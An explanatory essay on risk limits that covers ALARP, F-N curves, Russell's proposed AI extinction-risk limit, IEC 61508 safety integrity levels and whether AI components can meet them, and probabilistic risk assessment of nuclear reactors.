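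Keeping risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a legal duty, and HSE takes the phrase's meaning from court decisions. A company must add a safeguard unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. A plant whose risk is just inside the tolerable region must therefore reduce it further if a cheap improvement is available.

Suppose, for example, that a chemical plant has a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an explosion that would kill 50 people. That is 0.005 expected deaths per year. A new valve would halve the risk and last 30 years, so it would prevent

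0.0025 × 30 = 0.075 expected deaths.

If society values preventing one death at £2 million, the valve is worth £150,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject it at £300,000. Under ALARP the company would probably have to buy it, because a cost of twice the benefit is hardly grossly disproportionate. According to HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major accident hazards, the judgment should also consider the potential for many deaths at once, which could justify spending even more.

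HSE has a separate criterion for accidents that kill 50 or more people, which it regards as intolerable if their estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. It meant this figure for major industrial sites and derived it from the risk that society had been prepared to tolerate around the installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames. In practice, the criterion has less force than the limits for individuals. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* describes a policy of not enforcing reductions that only the risk of multiple deaths would justify. HSE expects companies to make the cheaper improvements voluntarily and to wait until the end of a plant's life to make bigger ones.

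HSE's figure of one in 5,000 per year doesn't transfer directly to AI, even though fifty deaths is also close to California's severity limit for an AI catastrophe. The figure applies to one site whose neighbours HSE can identify, and a single AI model can reach people in every country.

### Should larger accidents have stricter limits?

HSE's criterion is one point on a graph called an F-N curve, which has the number of deaths N along the bottom and the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people up the side. Both axes go up in powers of ten. A regulator draws a straight limit line on the graph, and an installation fails if any part of its curve lies above the line. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority proposed an early version of the graph for reactors in 1967, though he measured the size of an accident by how much radioactive iodine escaped.

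The slope of the line determines how much stricter the limit becomes as accidents get larger. With a slope of −1, accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. An installation exactly on this line can expect as many deaths per year from accidents that kill 100 to 1,000 people as from those that kill 10 to 100. A regulator that chooses this slope treats a death as equally bad whether it happens alone or with many others. A regulator averse to large accidents chooses a steeper line.

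American regulators considered both kinds. In 1980, the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety suggested slight aversion, with a coefficient of 1.2 for early deaths. If the coefficient works as an exponent, an accident with 1,000 early deaths counts as 1,000^1.2, or about 4,000. In 1981, two engineers at the reactor company General Atomics proposed a slope of −1 for property damage.

The choice of slope matters little near the starting point, but its effect becomes enormous farther away. The table extends three lines from HSE's criterion, which HSE did not intend for the largest accidents shown.

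| Deaths | Slope −1 | Slope −1.2 | Slope −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 500 | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 8 billion | 1.3 × 10⁻¹² | 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 7.8 × 10⁻²¹ |

One reason to prefer a steeper line is that a large accident does damage beyond the deaths it causes. The NRC worried that severe reactor accidents would erode public confidence in nuclear power. A town may never recover from losing 1,000 people in a day, even though a country carries on when separate accidents kill as many over a year. Society may also want tighter control of threats it does not understand. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* gives the example of genetically modified organisms.

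The objection is that aversion to large accidents leads to more deaths. A regulator who counts an accident with 1,000 deaths as 4,000 would rather prevent that accident than 3,900 accidents that kill one person each, so 2,900 more people would die. People at risk from small accidents could reasonably complain that their deaths would count for less.

This objection is much weaker against a stricter limit for extinction. Extinction would also prevent the lives of all future generations, and nobody would be left to recover or learn from the mistake. Anyone who cares about those losses has a reason to make the limit more than proportionally stricter at the far end of the curve, whatever they think about accidents with 1,000 deaths.

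### Russell's argument for an extinction limit

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has used nuclear safety to argue for a limit of this kind. He told the journalist Damian Whitworth, in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), that humanity should tolerate an extinction risk no higher than somewhere between one in 100 million and one in a billion. The argument has these steps:

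1. Society accepts a nuclear meltdown with a probability of at most one in 10 million per year.
2. Human extinction would be far worse than a meltdown.
3. A worse outcome needs a lower limit, in this case 10 to 100 times lower.
4. The acceptable probability of extinction is therefore between one in 100 million and one in a billion per year.
5. The actual probability of extinction from AI is far higher.
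6. AI systems are therefore "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow".

Russell's figure of one in 10 million in Step 1 does not match the American figures. The NRC's benchmark for core damage is one in 10,000 per reactor-year, which is 1,000 times looser, and even its guideline for a large early release is 100 times looser. Designers of new reactors calculate much lower probabilities than the benchmark, so Russell's figure may be closer to those of the best designs than to what the regulator requires. If Russell had started from one in 10,000 and kept everything else the same, his limit would have been between one in 100,000 and one in a million per year.

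Step 3 errs in the other direction, because a factor of 10 to 100 is very small compared with the difference in deaths between a meltdown and extinction. If a meltdown kills 1,000 people, extinction would kill 8 million times as many, so a proportional limit would be 8 million times stricter. Dividing the NRC's 10⁻⁴ by 8 million gives about 10⁻¹¹ per year, which is stricter than either end of Russell's range.

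If natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes have a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity each year, the NRC's 0.1% rule would limit the added risk from AI to one in a billion per year. This agrees with the strict end of Russell's range, but it depends on an assumed background rate and on a percentage that the NRC chose for people living near power plants. Because the different methods give limits between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻¹¹, Russell's range is a defensible choice from the middle but does not follow from nuclear regulation.

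The evidence for step 5 is opinion. Whitworth reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the probability of catastrophic harm to humanity from AI at 25%, Elon Musk at 20% and Sundar Pichai of Google at 10%. These estimates cover all future AI, with no stated period, and "catastrophic harm" may include outcomes short of extinction. Russell's multiples in step 6 would be right for an annual risk of 0.1%, or roughly 10% over a century. If Amodei's 25% were the risk over ten years, the annual risk would be about 2.8%, and the multiples would rise to 3–30 million.

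At 0.1% per year, the risk from AI would exceed even the loosest of these limits, 10⁻⁵, by a factor of 100, so the conclusion that the risk is too high depends little on which limit is used. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to show either that the real probability is at least 100 times lower or that AI deserves a much looser limit than any of these.

### Benefits

Arguments for a looser limit usually start from AI's potential benefits, such as the great advances in medicine and productivity that AI companies expect. Regulators do take benefits into account. In its goals, the NRC compares the risks of nuclear power with those of other ways to generate electricity, and its advisory committee used an estimate that a coal plant's pollution kills 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours. A strict nuclear limit could therefore cause deaths if it led a country to burn more coal.

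To see how far this could move the limit, suppose that advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year. With 8 billion people alive, an extinction risk of p per year causes 8 billion × p expected deaths. The two are equal when

p = 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 1/8,000 per year.

This is 12,500 times looser than Russell's one in 100 million but eight times stricter than an annual risk of 0.1%. At 0.1%, AI would cause 8 million expected deaths a year while preventing one million. The calculation also leaves out future generations, who would lose far more from extinction than from slower medical progress.

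A fairer comparison is between building advanced AI now and building it later with better safeguards. Whitworth reports Russell's view that safe superintelligence is possible by a long and difficult route that companies are not taking. If that route took ten years longer, the delay would lead to 10 million deaths on the same assumption. A one-off reduction of 0.125 percentage points in the probability of extinction would offset those deaths. For someone who believes the risk is 10%, the delay would be worthwhile if ten more years of safety work removed more than about an eightieth of that risk. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.01% would reasonably refuse to wait. Most of the disagreement about benefits therefore comes from disagreement about the size of the risk.

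### Who consents

HSE tolerates ten times as much risk for a worker as for a member of the public. One justification is that workers know something about the danger, get paid for it and can leave, while people who live next to the plant may get nothing from it. The *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* makes the same point about the process industries, where one group may get the benefits and another the harms. It concludes that decisions have to rest on the most widely supported public attitude to risk, which Parliament defines in Britain.

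Extinction would affect everyone, including people who have never used AI and children too young to have a view. Russell told AFP that it is a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies take this gamble with every human being (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing ‘Russian roulette’ in the AI arms race*).

Requiring the consent of every person at risk would be too strict. Airplanes fly over people who object to them, and no reactor could operate if one neighbour had a veto. People with incurable diseases could also complain that nobody asked them before slowing AI down. Regulators instead consult the public. The NRC held workshops with industry and public interest groups, published its proposed goals for comment and tried them out for two years before adopting them. Consulting Americans gives some legitimacy to a limit on the risk from American reactors, whose accidents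 would mostly harm Americans. It gives much less to a limit on the risk of extinction, because most of the people at risk live in other countries and have no vote there. This is a reason to seek international agreement on the limit and, until there is one, to choose a stricter number than the developers' own governments might prefer.

### Dividing one limit among many developers

It is unclear whether Russell's range applies to each developer or to all of them together. Since humanity can only go extinct once, a limit on extinction makes sense only as a total. If the total is one in 100 million per year and there are 20 developers, dividing it equally gives each one in 2 billion. If each developer treats the whole limit as its own, the total risk could reach one in 5 million per year.

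The same problem arises with smaller catastrophes. If regulators applied HSE's limit of one in 5,000 per year for an accident killing 50 people to each of 20 AI developers, the combined risk could be as high as one in 250 per year, or nearly 10% over 25 years.

Aviation regulators could divide their limit by 100 because one manufacturer is responsible for all the failure conditions in its airplane, and the number of conditions stays roughly fixed once the design is complete. The number of AI developers can change every year. When a new company enters the field, either every developer's share of the limit shrinks, including for models already in use, or the total risk allowed grows. Dividing the limit by model instead of by company would reward developers for splitting one product into several.

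Nuclear regulators faced a milder version of this difficulty because the number of reactors also changes, but slowly. The Atomic Industrial Forum chose a core-damage limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year so that, across all expected reactors, an accident as serious as Three Mile Island would happen about once in several decades. AI regulators could plan for more developers than exist today and hold the unused shares of the limit in reserve. The NRC's advisory committee also supported the principle that no single issue should account for more than about 10% of a safety goal. A similar rule for AI could prevent one hazard, such as engineered pathogens, from using up the whole limit.

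Equal shares are cautious if developers are likely to fail together. The probability that at least one developer causes a catastrophe can't exceed the sum of their separate probabilities, and it is lower when the same flaw would affect them all. If 20 companies used a training method with one hidden flaw that would make any of their models cause a catastrophe, the total risk would be no higher than the risk from one company. But regulators would need to know how much the companies' risks overlap before they could allow each company a larger share. Separate shares also wouldn't cover catastrophes caused by interactions between different companies' models.

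A limit on the risk that each developer adds has a further loophole. One AI chief executive told Russell that his company could not leave the race because its rivals would overtake it. Such a company could argue that its model adds almost nothing to the risk, since a competitor would soon release something just as dangerous. All 20 developers could make this argument, and each might be right about its own effect, while the total risk stayed far above the limit. A regulator can close the loophole by assessing each model as if its rivals did not exist and counting the model's full risk against the developer's share.

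## How a safety function is given a band and shown to meet it

IEC 61508 describes how engineers can turn a limit on the risk a company may impose into requirements for the equipment that performs safety functions. A safety function is an action that an electronic system takes to prevent an accident, such as shutting a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. It needs a sensor, a controller that runs software, and a device that carries out the action. Each safety function gets one of the standard's four safety integrity levels (SILs). The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) published the first edition of the standard in 1998 and the current one in 2010, and other committees have adapted it for process plants, railways, machinery and cars.

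### From the unprotected risk to a SIL

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, applies the method to a tank whose pressure can exceed its design limit.

1. Estimate the unprotected risk. Without a safety function, the pressure would exceed the limit about once in 5 years.
2. Compare it with the tolerable risk. The company accepts this event once in 10,000 years.
3. Work out the required reduction. The risk has to fall by a factor of 10,000 / 5 = 2,000.
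4. Assign the reduction to a safety function. A demand is an occasion when the function has to act. If one function provides the whole reduction, it may fail on at most one demand in 2,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁴.
5. Look up the band. A probability of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per demand lies in SIL 3.

| SIL | Low demand: probability of failure per demand | High demand or continuous use: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
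| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The standard counts failures per demand if the function acts less than once a year, as with many emergency shutdowns, and per hour if it acts more often or runs continuously. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because a year has roughly 10,000 hours (Redmill, 2000, *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*). A function that gets one demand a year and fails on one demand in 10,000 will fail to prevent one accident every 10,000 years on average, or about 10⁻⁸ per hour.

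The lower limit of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁹ per hour, is also the aviation limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Some industries exclude SIL 4 because they consider it unrealistic to build and operate a function that reliable, though many railway signalling functions depend on SIL 4.

Engineers can also divide the reduction among several safeguards. In the tank example, they could pair an electronic function that fails on one demand in 100 with a mechanical relief valve that fails on one in 20. If the two fail independently, both fail on one demand in 2,000. The electronic function then needs only SIL 2. Its failure probability is on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, and Lundteigen assigns boundary values to the stricter band. The valve gets no SIL because the standard doesn't cover purely mechanical equipment.

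Most plants already have some safeguards, so analysts often need to work out how much more risk reduction is required. Lundteigen describes a tank whose existing safeguards reduce explosions to one in 833 years, when the limit is one in 10,000. Adding a SIL 1 function that fails on one demand in 20 reduces them to one in 16,667 years, which meets the limit. Analysts may credit the plant's ordinary control system with at most a tenfold reduction, because any larger credit would treat it as reliable enough to hold a SIL.

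The assigned band is only as accurate as the estimate in step 1, which often comes from expert judgement or a company's standard values. If the tank's pressure would actually exceed the limit once a year without protection, the required reduction is 10,000 and the function has to reach the edge of SIL 4. A fivefold error in the unprotected risk can therefore put the requirement in the wrong band.

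### Calculating the hardware's failure probability

To show that the function meets its band, engineers first calculate how often its hardware will fail. Take one channel, meaning a complete chain from sensor to valve. Suppose it suffers dangerous failures that no alarm reveals at a rate of one per million hours, and that technicians test it once a year. A failure can happen at any time between tests, so it stays hidden for half a year on average. The channel is therefore out of action for this fraction of the time:

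10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 0.0044.

A demand that arrives at a random moment will find the channel failed with the same probability, which is in SIL 2.

Now add a second, identical channel that can do the whole job alone. The function fails only if both channels are down at once. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, give the average hidden time as half the test interval after a first failure and a third of it after a second. With a failure rate λ and a test interval τ, the calculation has three parts:

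- One of the two channels fails at a rate of 2λ.
- The other fails before the next test with a probability of about λτ/2, so the function loses both channels at a rate of 2λ × λτ/2 = λ²τ.
- This state lasts τ/3 on average, so the probability of failure per demand is λ²τ × τ/3 = (λτ)²/3.

With the numbers above, that is 0.00876² / 3, or about 0.000026, which is in SIL 4. Squaring 0.0044 would give 0.000019, which is too low because both channels are most likely to be down at the same time of year, just before the test.

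The second channel improves the function by two bands only if the channels fail independently. But a technician may calibrate both sensors wrongly, or both may come from the same faulty batch. These are common-cause failures, in which several safeguards fail for one shared reason. Engineers usually assume that a fixed share β of each channel's failures are common-cause. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using PDS method*, add a term for these failures, which is βλτ/2 for two channels. With β at 5%, this term is 0.05 × 0.0044 ≈ 0.00022. Independent failures add about 0.00002, so the total is about 0.00024, which is in SIL 3.

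| Share of failures with a common cause | Probability of failure per demand | Band |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.000026 | SIL 4 |
| 1% | 0.000069 | SIL 4 |
| 5% | 0.00024 | SIL 3 |
| 10% | 0.00046 | SIL 3 |
| 25% | 0.0011 | SIL 2 |
| 100% | 0.0044 | SIL 2 |

If 5% of each channel's failures come from common causes, assuming independence overstates the function's safety by a whole band. At that share, common causes account for about 90% of the function's remaining failures, so a third identical channel would barely help if the same causes disabled it too. To claim SIL 4, an engineer would have to show that the share is below about 1.7%. This is hard to show from failure records because joint failures are rare, so engineers often estimate the share by scoring the design against a checklist. Lundteigen notes in *Reliability Analysis* that reliability models of safety functions must include common-cause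 failures.

The calculation has other weak points. For example, its result depends on the test interval. A single channel that technicians test every month has a calculated probability of failure on demand of 0.00037, which is in SIL 3. IEC 61508 therefore also sets a minimum number of faults that the hardware must tolerate. Lundteigen calls these rules "brake pads" on trust in the calculation, since an optimistic failure rate can make a design look safer than it is. For a complex programmable device in which 85% of failures are safe or quickly detected, one channel supports at most SIL 1 and two channels at most SIL 2. A pair of such devices would therefore not qualify for SIL 3 even with a calculated probability of 0.00024.

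Good field data can justify simpler rules. The certification company exida suggests 30 million operating hours of data from at least ten different applications, which 1,000 devices would take 3.4 years to accumulate. A hardware or software upgrade during that time could invalidate the data. After installation, the plant's owner has to record failures and recalculate the probability from them, and can then correct an estimate that was too optimistic.

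### Why software gets prescribed methods

These formulas describe random hardware failures, which come from wear or chance defects. Engineers can estimate the rate of these failures from many similar parts. Software doesn't wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that a design fault causes a failure whenever the triggering conditions recur. If a programmer stores the tank's pressure in a variable that can't hold a number above 255, the function will work at 254 and fail at 256 every time. Two channels that run this program will fail together, so the common-cause share for this fault is 100%.

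A systematic failure can still have a probability, because nobody knows whether the program contains such a fault or how often the pressure will pass 255. But engineers can't look up that probability in a parts handbook, and testing long enough to measure it is impractical for the stricter bands. IEC 61508 therefore specifies more demanding development methods for higher SILs.

The standard has many tables of these methods. Some are mandatory, such as documenting each step of development, and must take a more effective form at higher levels. The standard "highly recommends" others, and a developer who leaves one out has to explain why. At all four levels, it highly recommends a programming language whose compiler can check for many kinds of error, and at SIL 3 and 4 it also highly recommends automated searches for error-prone code. Before the system starts up, independent assessors spot-check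 the main documents and interview the staff. This typically takes a few days of preparation and one or two days on site.

"SIL 3" means a failure rate for the hardware and a set of methods for the software. The standard assumes that these methods make the software's contribution to failure negligible, so the engineer in the example can report the hardware figure of 0.00024. But if a hidden fault in the shared program would disable both channels on one demand in 1,000, the true figure is about 0.0012, which is in SIL 2, and the calculation would not show this.

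### Cars and aircraft

The automotive standard ISO 26262 has four levels, from ASIL A to the strictest, ASIL D. Engineers score each hazard for severity (1 to 3), for how often the driving situation arises (1 to 4) and for how hard it is for the driver to avoid harm (1 to 3). The standard sets the level using a table, but adding the scores gives the same result: 10 means ASIL D, 9 means C, 8 means B and 7 means A. Steering that locks at motorway speed would score 3 + 4 + 3 = 10. An equally severe and uncontrollable hazard in an uncommon driving situation would score 3 + 2 + 3 = 8 and need only ASIL B.

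At ASIL D, random hardware failures should violate the safety requirement less than once per 100 million hours. Software has no such target, and developers instead follow tables of recommended methods, as they do under IEC 61508. An older guideline for car software, published by the Motor Industry Software Reliability Association in 1994, described failure rates in words such as "extremely improbable". Redmill explains that its authors left out numbers because nobody could measure such low rates for software with confidence.

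Aviation makes the same division. The FAA's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour applies to a calculation of how failures combine, while the standard DO-178C covers the software. DO-178C has five levels, from A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, to E, for software with no effect on safety. Level A has 71 objectives, compared with 26 for Level D. At Level A, the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program opens a valve when the pressure is high and the pump is off, the testers have to vary the pressure alone and then the pump alone. DO-178C states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, so an analyst may not use 10⁻⁹ as the failure rate of a Level A program in the calculation for the whole airplane.

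IEC 61508 is less clear on this point, because its software methods carry the same SIL labels as its numerical bands.

### Do the methods achieve the band?

Redmill, a safety consultant, argues that a developer can follow every prescribed method and still miss the band. He cites a warning by Hamilton and Rees against concluding that a system is SIL 3 because the customer required SIL 3 and the developer followed the SIL 3 process. This shows only that the developer followed the standard. Methods were assigned to levels by judgement, not from measured failure rates. Johnson, in *Safety Integrity Levels*, calls the reasoning circular because developers use a recommended process when they can't measure the software's failure rate, but without that measurement they can't tell whether the process worked.

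Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, finds "no technical basis" for linking the recommended techniques to the failure rates, and tests the link on a real project. He uses a formula for the worst failure rate that software can have after testing. If N faults are present when testing begins, and developers fix each one the first time it causes a failure, the expected failure rate after T hours is at most

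N / (e × T), where e ≈ 2.718.

The limit exists because a fault that causes frequent failures will probably show up during the test, while a fault that stays hidden probably causes failures only rarely. The worst case is a fault in between, which would cause one failure per T hours on average.

Bishop's project had 200,000 lines of new code, and its developers followed a SIL 1 process. They found 800 faults, 25 of them dangerous. Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when the final tests began. For 1,060 hours of testing, the formula gives a guaranteed minimum of 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures. SIL 1 requires at least 100,000 hours, so this minimum is 35 to 70 times too short.

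The formula is deliberately pessimistic, and the system later ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. But even Bishop's most generous estimate, which he calls unjustified, was 14,000 hours, or a seventh of the requirement. The system was still safe enough for its purpose because safeguards outside the software limited the harm. This is only one project, though Bishop considers its data fairly typical of SIL 1 developments.

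He also points out that longer programs have more faults. The same methods would leave about 20 times as many faults in 200,000 lines as in 10,000, so a fixed list of methods can't correspond to a fixed failure rate.

Lundteigen's account of the standard contains a reply to these criticisms. A programmer can't work out what to do differently from a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, whereas a SIL comes with specific requirements for design, tools and checks. The calculated probabilities also leave out some kinds of failure and rest on uncertain data, so a standard that relied on them alone would miss much of the danger. Bishop's own model gives some support for the extra rigour at higher SILs, because each step up requires ten times fewer dangerous faults, although it is hard to say how much the methods reduce faults in practice. Redmill accepts that following the methods increases confidence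 in the software.

This is a good defence of requiring the methods, but it doesn't show that software written with SIL 3 methods fails dangerously less than once in 10 million hours. A standard could keep the methods and drop the implied rate, as DO-178C does. Bishop instead suggests stating the software requirement as a limit on dangerous faults and making developers show that their process achieves it. With 10,000 hours of testing, SIL 1 would require at least a 73% probability that the program contains no dangerous fault, and SIL 4 would require at least 99.97%. Developers would then have an explicit claim to defend, though evidence for 99.97% would be very hard to find.

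### Can a trained AI component hold a SIL?

A trained AI component fits badly into this scheme because it is software, but nobody wrote its behaviour line by line. Lundteigen writes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 does not permit AI, and identifies four properties that the standard expects of software and that AI makes hard to achieve:

- A correct specification. The training data specify the behaviour only implicitly.
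- Freedom from design faults. Reviewers can't read a trained model as they would ordinary code.
- Simplicity. The standard restricts what safety software may do so that engineers can verify it fully, and trained models aren't very transparent.
- Predictability. A model may behave unexpectedly if its training data were incomplete or its performance degrades over time.

In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Braband, of the train manufacturer Siemens Mobility, and Schäbe, of the certification company TÜV Rheinland, read the standard more narrowly. They take the entry on AI in its tables to concern systems that correct faults while they are running. The entry marks these systems "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4, though a developer may still use a technique with that mark if they justify it. This reading may be right about the wording, but it removes none of Lundteigen's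 four difficulties.

Braband and Schäbe's answer to the question "Does AI need a SIL?" depends on what happens when the system fails. The risk analysis treats the control system as a black box, so it doesn't matter whether it contains a neural network or ordinary code. An assistance system that a human can always override normally doesn't need a SIL, but a self-driving car or a robot that gives patients medicine does.

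Unlike the usual treatment of software, their proposal for meeting the SIL treats machine learning as a statistical procedure, like fitting a line to data, whose errors have a probability. This lets them give the AI part of the failure probability normally allotted to random hardware failures. A SIL 1 function may fail on at most 0.1 of demands, which they split equally between the hardware and the AI. In their example, the AI sorts objects into two classes by a single measurement. They divide its 0.05 into 0.025 for misclassification and 0.025 for the chance that the training sample was misleading. The second figure is twice 0.0125 because the calculation uses two estimated quantities, each with a confidence level of 98.75%.

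Dividing the SIL 4 budget of 0.0001 in the same way would require a misclassification probability of 0.000025 and a confidence level of 99.99875%. Braband and Schäbe assume that the measurements follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. A misclassification probability of 0.025 depends on the shape of the curve about two standard deviations from the mean, and a sample of a few hundred objects will include some that far out. A probability of 0.000025 depends on its shape about four standard deviations out, where only one object in 40,000 falls. An ordinary sample would contain none, so the claim would rest almost entirely on the assumed curve. A real image classifier has thousands of inputs, and nobody knows the right curve for them.

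A trained classifier with fixed settings gives the same wrong answer each time it gets the same input, so its failures are systematic and look random only because the inputs vary. An error rate of 1% therefore holds only for inputs like those in the test, and it can rise sharply on other inputs. If two copies of the classifier run in parallel for redundancy and both get the same input, they fail together on 1% of demands, rather than the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent. Two models that different teams trained on different data would probably fail together less often, but the teams would have to measure how often.

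Braband and Schäbe describe their example as academic and pose a simpler-looking problem as a research challenge. The problem is to find checkable assumptions that would support a safety argument for a classifier that sorts points on a flat surface into two classes, when the process that produced the points is unknown. If nobody can solve it, at least some kinds of AI can't be used in safety functions.

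The ISO/IEC technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. According to the report, if scientists understand the relationship between the inputs and the correct output, engineers can build a transparent model and show that it is compatible with the safety requirements, but people often use AI because no scientific model of the problem exists. The testing difficulties it lists include the lack of a specification in advance, limited test coverage and changes in the environment over time. Its countermeasures include diverse models, statistical evaluation, and a supervising function that keeps the AI within safe limits.

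TR 5469 offers guidance but sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, keeps the same scope and will have one part each for requirements, guidance and examples. ISO/IEC reports that it registered the requirements project in May 2024 and that the comment period on a draft of the examples closed in April 2026.

For now, the most practical solution is to assign the SIL to a conventional system instead of the AI. Braband and Schäbe recommend a simple one that checks every dangerous decision and blocks the harmful ones. For example, an AI could control a chemical plant's temperature to save energy, while a conventional shutdown function with the required SIL cuts off the heat above 200 °C. The AI can then be as complicated as its developers like, because the safety argument depends on the shutdown function. This works if danger can be detected with a simple rule and the conventional system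 can act in time.

Frontier AI seldom meets the first condition, because no simple rule can determine whether a long answer about virology would help someone build a weapon. AI companies instead rely on classifiers, which are usually trained models too, so the problem of demonstrating a failure rate moves from the main model to the classifier. The demands also differ from those on a pressure valve, because an attacker can look for the classifier's weak points. If a classifier misses 1% of dangerous requests and an attacker tries 100 different wordings with independent chances of success, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Engineers therefore can't use a failure probability per demand measured on ordinary requests to assign a SIL against someone who keeps trying until the safeguard fails.

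## Probabilities calculated from models of whole systems

A safety integrity level describes one safety function, but a nuclear reactor has many, and its operators and outside power supply can also contribute to an accident. Engineers estimate the probability of an accident in the whole plant using probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), which calculates it from a model of how component failures and other events combine. PRA can give a figure such as one accident in 85,000 years for a plant that has run for only ten, because most of its inputs describe events that happen often enough for engineers to count them.

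### A small event tree and fault tree

PRA uses two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with one initiating event, such as a power cut, and traces forward the ways it could develop. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as the loss of emergency power, and traces backward to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it.

An imaginary reactor has a core, which holds the fuel and needs cooling even after shutdown. The reactor loses grid power once in 20 years. Two diesel generators then start, and either one can run the cooling pumps. If both fail, a steam-driven pump can cool the core until its control batteries run out.

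The fault tree gives the probability that both generators fail. Suppose that each one fails to start on 1% of demands, stops while running on another 1%, and is out for repair 0.5% of the time. Any of these is enough to lose the generator, so an "or" gate adds them to get about 0.025. Losing emergency power takes both generators, so an "and" gate multiplies: 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625. The generators also share a fuel tank, and contaminated fuel would stop both with a probability of 0.001. A second "or" gate adds this common-cause failure:

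0.000625 + 0.001 ≈ 0.0016.

The event tree uses this result at its first branch. Suppose also that the steam-driven pump fails 5% of the times it is needed, and that in 10% of cases the grid stays down until the batteries are empty.

| Emergency power | Steam-driven pump | Grid returns in time | Outcome | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Not needed | Safe | 0.05 |
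| Fails | Works | Yes | Safe | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Fails | Works | No | Core damage | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Fails | Fails | Not relevant | Core damage | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The two paths to core damage add up to about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or once in 85,000 years. Nobody could observe that rate directly, but operators can check most of the inputs. In one year, 100 such plants would lose grid power five times between them, and their monthly tests would include 2,400 generator starts, of which about 24 would fail.

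In a full PRA, analysts build a tree for every initiating event they can think of and add up the frequencies of all the paths to core damage. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* gives a typical total of 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year).

### The Reactor Safety Study

Before probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), regulators could only ask experts for their opinions. In 1957, the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) polled experts on a reactor accident that could kill 3,400 people, and put its probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that the AEC also admitted nobody would ever know the exact figure.

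By 1971, NASA and aircraft manufacturers had developed fault trees that could also be applied to reactors, according to the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The AEC wanted to convince the public that accidents were very unlikely, and in 1972 it commissioned a study under Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study took three years and 70 person-years of work. Rasmussen's team analysed two American reactors in detail, one of each main type, and extended the results to the 100 plants expected by about 1980.

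The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 reactor-years, with an uncertainty of a factor of five in each direction, or a range from once in 4,000 to once in 100,000. Few core melts would kill anyone quickly in its model, so the estimated risk to the public was far lower. The executive summary put a person's chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion per year, compared with one in 2 million for lightning. A later NRC history acknowledges that the summary presented these figures with more confidence than the data justified.

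### The Lewis review

The study drew so much criticism that the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, found event and fault trees sound and wanted the NRC to use them more. They could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but they were certain that its uncertainty factor of five was too small.

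One of their main examples was the study's treatment of common-cause failures. Rasmussen's team wanted the probability that three neighbouring control rods, which shut the reactor down, would all fail. A single rod fails with a probability of 10⁻⁴. If the three fail independently, the answer is 10⁻¹². If one failure in 100 takes the other rods with it, the answer is 10⁻⁶. The team took the geometric mean of these two figures:

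√(10⁻¹² × 10⁻⁶) = 10⁻⁹.

The ordinary average would have been about 5 × 10⁻⁷, 500 times higher, and nothing known about control rods favoured either average. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

They preferred a calculation from operating records. The NRC's staff had found one case of a failed shutdown system in 659 reactor-years. With monthly tests, such a fault stays hidden for about two weeks, or 1/26 of a year, so an emergency would find the system failed with a probability of

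1/659 × 1/26 ≈ 6 × 10⁻⁵.

This was four to five times the study's estimate.

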